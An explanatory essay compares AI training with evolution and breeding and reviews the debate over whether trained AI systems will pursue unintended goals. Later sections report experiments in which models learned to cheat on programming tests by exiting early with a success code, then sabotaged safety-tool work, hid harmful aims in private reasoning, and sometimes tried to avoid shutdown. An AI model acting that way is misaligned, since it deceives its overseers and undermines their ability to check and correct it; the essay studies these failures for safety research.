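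Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection when it gives a whole attempt a single score. Selection also depends on the overall result of a life, and both processes can preserve useless traits that accompany success. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model happens to produce, just as a breeder can choose only among the puppies that are born. But the weights still change by gradient descent, so the two processes are similar in how they score behaviour, not in how the score changes the model.

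Breeding is also the closest match to AI training in who sets the criterion for success. Developers choose the reward for a model, as breeders choose which dogs have puppies. In nature nobody chooses what counts as fitness, and in lifetime learning the criterion comes largely from inherited reward circuits. Developers have less control in pretraining, where they choose the text but the correct answer at each step is whatever the writer put next.

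The table gives a rough judgement of how well each proposal fits.

| Proposal | What changes | Information passed on | Later learning | Signal | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as a lifetime | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| Training as evolution, in-context learning as a lifetime | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Design as evolution, training as a lifetime | Good | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
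| Training as selective breeding | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |

Byrnes's proposal does best on what one generation passes to the next but badly on the last two questions, because engineers can understand what they are changing and plan ahead. The scores should not be added up, because which question matters depends on what someone wants to infer. The five questions also leave out Buckman's best arguments, which are about the amount of data and the speed of in-context learning.

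### The four routes in a trained model

Behaviour stored in a model's weights by training is the closest equivalent to a developmental regularity. A model can translate French at the start of a session without any examples in its input, so it needs no experience from that session. But it had a great deal of relevant experience in pretraining, whereas the burrowing mice had never touched sand. Its ability to translate counts as inborn only on Buckman's view, which treats a session as a lifetime, but Byrnes's view counts it as learned.

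Decision rules correspond to conditional policies, in which the model's response depends on some feature of the situation. For example, a model might search the web if a question concerns recent events and answer from memory otherwise. The match is loose because a model with fixed weights is always responding to its input, so nearly all its behaviour would qualify. The term is more useful when a few cues determine the response, as two empty flowers do for a bumblebee.

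Training also leaves biases that affect later learning. The AI researcher Naomi Saphra told *Quanta Magazine* (2025) she had learned that an easy task early in training does serious harm at larger scales, because the model gets locked into simple solutions. She had been training networks on social media posts, and it had seemed natural to start with more orderly text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, until the network learned the basic structure. The effect is a little like imprinting, where what a gosling learns in its first days limits what it learns later, but the network's early bias was not selected for being useful. Midler and Pan Vazquez provide a closer parallel, since their networks inherited a bias that made later learning faster, though their evidence was rated incomplete in *eLife*'s 2026 assessment.

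The reward in reinforcement learning is something like an evolved goal, since developers specify it and the model has to find a way to get it. But an animal's reward circuits are part of its brain and keep working for life. A model's reward usually comes from a separate program or model that scores its attempts, and it stops when training ends. A deployed model may still try different approaches to a problem, but no new reward adjusts its weights.

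The reward also tends to arrive late. In the method Sutskever describes, a model learns nothing until its finished attempt is graded. A value function, the kind of running estimate that temporal-difference learning produces, could provide feedback much earlier, as when a chess player loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. Patel mentioned that the DeepSeek-R1 paper had suggested such estimates may be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, but Sutskever expects them to become useful. He suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear.

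## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained AI systems

A model normally stops receiving reward when its training ends, so what it pursues afterwards depends on the weights that training produced. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect models to pursue something different from what their developers rewarded, and they often cite human evolution as evidence.

1. Natural selection favoured genes that increased inclusive fitness.
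2. It produced people, who can plan ahead and understand what fitness is, but who do not pursue fitness as such.
3. A process that selects by some criterion can therefore produce a capable planner that does not pursue that criterion.
4. Training an AI system is enough like natural selection for the same thing to happen.
5. So training a system on a criterion need not produce a system that pursues it.

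This conclusion is weak, since "need not" is compatible with training that usually works. Some supporters of the argument draw the much stronger conclusion that very capable AI systems will by default have goals so far from the intended ones that the result is a catastrophe. Several objections seriously undermine the strong conclusion but not the weak one.

### From ice cream to superintelligence

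The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the first two premises in a short essay about human appetites, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), whose title comes from a remark by Tooby and Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat led human ancestors to scarce, vital food. The same taste now leads people to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky argues that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless starving. People eat cookies because they like the taste, and they like it because such tastes helped past generations. This liking is an evolved goal, but it does not involve any aim of spreading genes.

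In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues turned this into a claim about machine learning. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for better weights. If it produces a network that itself searches through possible plans, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. They call gradient descent the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*. Programmers specify the base optimizer's objective but not the mesa-optimizer's, which is whatever happened to work well in training.

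They illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

The two objectives always give the same score in training, so the reward cannot favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that has learned the second objective will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

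Hubinger and colleagues use humans as a natural example, with evolution as the base optimizer and brains as mesa-optimizers. A person's decision not to have children may show that the brain's objective differs from evolution's. But they say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny. They present it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that mesa-optimizers can exist.

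Others have relied more heavily on the comparison with evolution. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicted a "sharp left turn". He thinks that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the conditions of its training, much as human abilities turned out to be good enough for a moon landing, but that its good behaviour will not extend in the same way. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex in order to increase it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

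Soares expects this difference because a system can learn to think accurately and plan well from many different tasks, so training can start almost anywhere and still produce a capable system. Nothing comparable brings the system's goals closer to its developers' goals, and almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being shut down. A company might train a system to accept shutdown in hundreds of video games and then find that it stops accepting shutdown once it understands its own situation.

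Soares says he is stating this position more than arguing for it. He expects little further warning, and does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his position. This makes the prediction hard to test in advance, so the case for it depends heavily on the human precedent.

Yudkowsky and Soares drew the strong conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which repeats the comparison with evolution in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. But the two processes differ, and in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says the most important difference is that gradient descent can pass far more information into what it shapes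 than natural selection can.

### What selection could not reach

Pope rejects the premise that AI training is enough like natural selection for the comparison to hold. Selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that influence learning and reward, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself. Pope therefore thinks that the way people learn from reward is a better guide to AI than the way their species evolved. Human learning also provides billions of examples, whereas human evolution provides only one. In 2022 he roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 per cent of the evidence about the goals of trained AI systems and human evolution 4 per cent. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

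He also argues that selection could not have made people value fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so nobody could care about it more than anyone else did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that, to pursue fitness, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of how their actions affected its spread, because nothing they could see or feel would have taught them about it.

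This explains a large part of the human case, and it points to a difference between human evolution and the training of language models. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about honesty and human welfare, so developers can reward behaviour connected with concepts it already has. But a system can have a concept without pursuing it as a goal. An agent in the red-door mazes could tell doors from other objects and still head for anything red.

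Pope's own precedent also somewhat complicates his case, since he grants that people do not simply pursue their reward signals. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them enormous pleasure but killed a relative, because they have come to value the relative. This is another case in which learners' goals differ from the signal that trained them. Pope finds it fairly reassuring, because people's values usually resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, would be unlikely to use great power to rid the world of them.

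One commenter on his essay drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same facts. Human reward circuits respond to sex, food and company, which are imperfect guides to fitness, probably because fitness itself was too hard a target. Selection produced targets that were easy to learn and good enough at the time. It worked through millions or billions of attempts, and a failed one was rarely a disaster for everybody else. The developers of a very powerful AI system could not count on having so many attempts or on their failures being so contained.

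### Whether one jump predicts another

Soares also uses evolution as evidence that abilities can rise suddenly. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. AI developers already keep what training produces, so he thinks AI has no comparable gain to make from keeping learning that would otherwise be lost.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that everyone would find history reassuring about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people consciously pursued fitness. He concludes that the actual history must be some evidence in the other direction.

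Pope answered in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that some general tendency makes growing intelligence jump, in machines as well as in animals, and let J be the jump that humans made. Bayes's rule gives

odds of H after seeing J = odds of H before × P(J | H) / P(J | not H)

The human jump is strong evidence for a general tendency if the jump would have been unlikely without one. Pope thinks culture made the jump nearly certain either way, so on his view it is only weak evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a general tendency is 50 per cent likely, and that it would make the jump certain. If the jump had a 10 per cent chance of happening without the tendency, the fact that it happened raises the probability of the tendency to 91 per cent. If that chance was 95 per cent, the probability rises only to 51 per cent.

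Mowshowitz is right that an observation must be some evidence if the opposite observation would have been, but it may be very weak evidence. He accepts that if the human jump was inevitable, people should discuss what caused it instead. He thinks the cause could return in another form, since AI systems that do AI research would pass on their discoveries, much as people do through culture. Pope also allows that progress could become very fast in this way, or through AI systems that gather their own training data. But he denies that either process would by itself make a system's goals go wrong, which Soares's prediction requires in addition to fast progress. The remaining dispute is about how future AI systems will behave, and human prehistory provides little evidence about that.

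### What people still want

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI and human motivation, disputes the premise that selection favoured fitness. He argues that selection favours traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light copy and one dark, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder finds all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third pale enough to breed. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the results are as follows.

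| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 | 40% | 32.5% |

The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly. It would therefore be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Soot from English factories gave dark moths better camouflage than pale ones, and cleaner air later reversed this.

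Sotala concludes that we should expect people to want the specific things selection favoured, and he thinks they mostly do. They want sex, but they also want children and look after them. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. Parents also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. If selection instilled such durable desires despite being a muddled process with shifting targets, training an AI towards one steady target might do better.

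The moth example is a good correction to careless language, but the argument does not depend on that language. Selection favoured certain desires because they tended to lead to surviving descendants, and those desires remain even where they no longer have that effect. Contraception is still a good example. One critic of Sotala's essay pointed out that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy.

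The same critic offered sperm donation as a harder case. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. A man who has two children but could have had two hundred gives up a hundredfold increase, and he can work this out without selection first shaping his behaviour. Yet almost no man donates in order to have more children. *A lot of people want kids*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas people compete fiercely for prestigious jobs and university places.

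Sperm donation is less open than this suggests, since sperm banks turn away most applicants and many countries limit how many families one donor can help. Still, if men wanted descendants the way they want status, there would surely be long queues and a black market. Sotala's answer was that human ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. This is true, and it explains the behaviour without invoking inner optimizers. It also supports the weak conclusion, because it describes intelligent creatures in new circumstances who understand the old criterion and ignore it.

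Yudkowsky and Soares propose a thought experiment in which a safe treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules and protects the child from every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people love their children and care nothing for their genes. This seems likely enough, but it is a prediction about an imaginary technology. Whether the parents count as successful also depends on the criterion, since they would fail completely at spreading their DNA while looking after their children well.

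### Drives that leave the behaviour open

In the comments on Sotala's essay, one commenter arranged human drives by how much they specify what a person does. This is a more useful way to think about which goals carry over to new circumstances. Breathing and blinking are at one end, where the drive and the behaviour are practically the same thing. Curiosity, justice, altruism and the fear of death are at the other end, and they specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. A curious person may read books, launch rockets or try to build an intelligent machine.

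Behaviour that comes from an open-ended drive can therefore change abruptly when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could do much about disease, and people often explained it as divine punishment. Then, within a few generations, people were making vaccines and had wiped out smallpox. They had found new ways to act on old drives, such as altruism and the fear of death. An observer who watched only their behaviour might think that a new drive had appeared.

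This fits the difference between a decision rule, like the jewel beetle's, and an evolved goal, like the human liking for sweetness. Past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what will happen when new options appear as a drive leaves more to learning and planning.

Sotala agreed that behaviour can change a great deal, but he thought our ancestors would have recognised the motives behind it. Someone whose child had died of a disease would understand why strangers wanted to eradicate it, and modern readers can understand the motives of Homer's characters. A warrior who despised office workers might change his mind once he learned how people earn love and respect in their society. Sotala suggested that people would generally be happy with the result if AI systems carried their drives into new circumstances in this way.

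Much depends on which drives an AI system has, since even a recognisable motive can lead to something terrible, as it does for many characters in Homer. Sotala compares modern people with their ancestors, who had the same inherited drives, whereas Soares compares them with the criterion that shaped those drives. Developers would be in the ancestors' position if a system shared their motives, but in the position of selection if it had only acquired motives that led to good scores. This distinction matters far more when the system has an open-ended drive, because a system that follows a fixed routine has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly.

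### Success by evolution's own measure

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) argues that the outcome should be judged by the number of gene copies, and that humans do extraordinarily well on this measure. He estimates that they have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly led species away from reproduction, he would expect the fossil record to contain intelligent species that became too absorbed in other things to breed, but nobody has found any. On this view, human history so far is like an AI project that went better than anyone had hoped.

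A commenter objected that selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not total numbers grow. For example, carriers of a gene could always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, while the gene also harms everyone around them, cutting all reproduction by 30 per cent once the whole population carries it. The gene would still spread to everyone, because carriers always do better than their neighbours. The population would then leave 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring for each one it left before. By the commenter's standard, people who could spread their genes and choose not to are failures, however many of them there are.

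Cannell considers this a technicality, since humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. The commenter is right about how selection works, but Cannell has a point about the comparison with AI. People who build AI want it to have good effects, and may not care whether it pursues those effects for their own sake. A system with slightly wrong goals that produced a flourishing world would succeed in the sense that matters to most of us.

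However, the high score comes largely from a time when human desires still led to children fairly reliably. It is weaker evidence of what happens once people can satisfy those desires without having children, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen a long way. Other commenters replied that selection will correct this, because groups that have more children will make up more of the next generation. It might, but only over many generations and only while selection keeps up with cultural change. The correction would also come from continued selection rather than from anything people had already learned to value. A deployed AI system would get a similar correction only if its developers could still retrain or replace it.

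### Trained systems that pursued the wrong thing

Researchers now have examples from AI systems as well as from evolution. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the end. Another agent had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

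These results closely match the red-door example, and for several years they were the standard evidence that such a failure could happen. They are also rather reassuring. The networks were small, and nothing in their training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand wall. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure noticeably less common. In the discussion of Sotala's essay, a reader pointed out that the cheese-seeking agent had been entirely consistent, since it kept doing exactly what its training had rewarded. Someone who looked at what the agent had done in training, rather than at what its designers intended, could have predicted the mistake.

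A November 2025 study from Anthropic used methods much closer to the way companies now train language models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on text that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to make a program exit early with the code that signals success, so that the testing software recorded a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating.

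The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave badly in ways that had never earned it a reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, including a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The detectors it produced were 65 per cent as effective as those from a normal model. When they asked about its goals, in about half of its responses its private reasoning involved hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer.

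The researchers then tried to repair the model. Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to the kind of question people ask a chatbot, made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. They had more success with a stranger remedy, which was to add a line to the model's instructions during reinforcement learning saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

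This is good evidence for the weak conclusion, although the cheating and the sabotage are different kinds of failure. The model learned to cheat because the scoring system rewarded cheating. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of *outer alignment*, a gap between the objective that programmers specify and what they want. The sabotage is more relevant to the argument from evolution, because it had never been rewarded.

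The sabotage also differs from the human case because it had never led to a high score, whereas sweet food and sex did lead to descendants in the past. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. Rewarding cheating would then strengthen the other kinds too, unless the instructions said that this kind of cheating was allowed. Natural selection had no counterpart to pretraining on human writing, so studying evolution would not have led anyone to predict this mechanism or find the remedy.

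An earlier experiment suggests that the effect does not depend on Anthropic's model or training tasks. In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues trained several models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a poor poem that satisfied a crude grading rule. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, afterwards sometimes produced fantasies about ruling as a dictator or tried to avoid being shut down. The models learned from written examples rather than from reward, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

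None of this shows that a company's ordinary training produces such a model, because MacDiarmid and colleagues described the tricks to their model in advance and chose tasks that allowed them. They also noticed the results without much difficulty. Less comfortingly, the repaired model passed the conversational tests but failed elsewhere. Soares had warned about such misleading reassurance, though he was thinking of far more capable systems.

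### Weak and strong conclusions

The human case is enough to refute the ‌claim that the criterion that shapes a mind automatically becomes its goal. Even Sotala, who thinks the comparison with evolution favours optimism if anything, does not dispute that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount. The commenter who described the range of drives replied that this was enough to support the argument. But whether a drift is dangerous depends on its size, its direction and whether anyone can correct it, and we cannot estimate any of these from one species.

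A single case is weak evidence of how often such processes produce planners with badly wrong goals. Suppose that some fixed share of them do, that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and that humans are a fair sample and count as one clear failure. The best estimate of the share then rises from a half to two-thirds, but the range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true share still runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. Pope and Cannell would reject even the assumptions behind this estimate.

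The strong conclusion also depends on which part of human life corresponds to the behaviour developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if AI systems care about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness, they will eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. That roughly follows, but people hardly care about genetic fitness. They care a great deal about their children, and Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about offspring. If he is right, an AI's concern for human values could survive a large increase in its ability, as parents' concern for their children has.

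Which comparison is better depends on whether training can instil concern for people directly, or only behaviour that looks like concern to whoever is scoring it. Developers, unlike natural selection, can look for goals that fit the training equally well, as Langosco's group did with the coin, and vary the examples until those goals no longer fit equally well. They can also examine a model's reasoning and start again if they dislike what they find. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that any solution would have to exploit some difference between AI development and human evolution, so the human example can't show by itself which proposals will fail.

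All of these methods require people to recognise bad behaviour. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether people can do so. Optimists tend to imagine AI systems that work under close human supervision, while pessimists imagine systems that act and learn largely on their own. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. On either view, good behaviour under supervision is limited evidence of how a system will behave once it starts learning things its supervisors cannot check.
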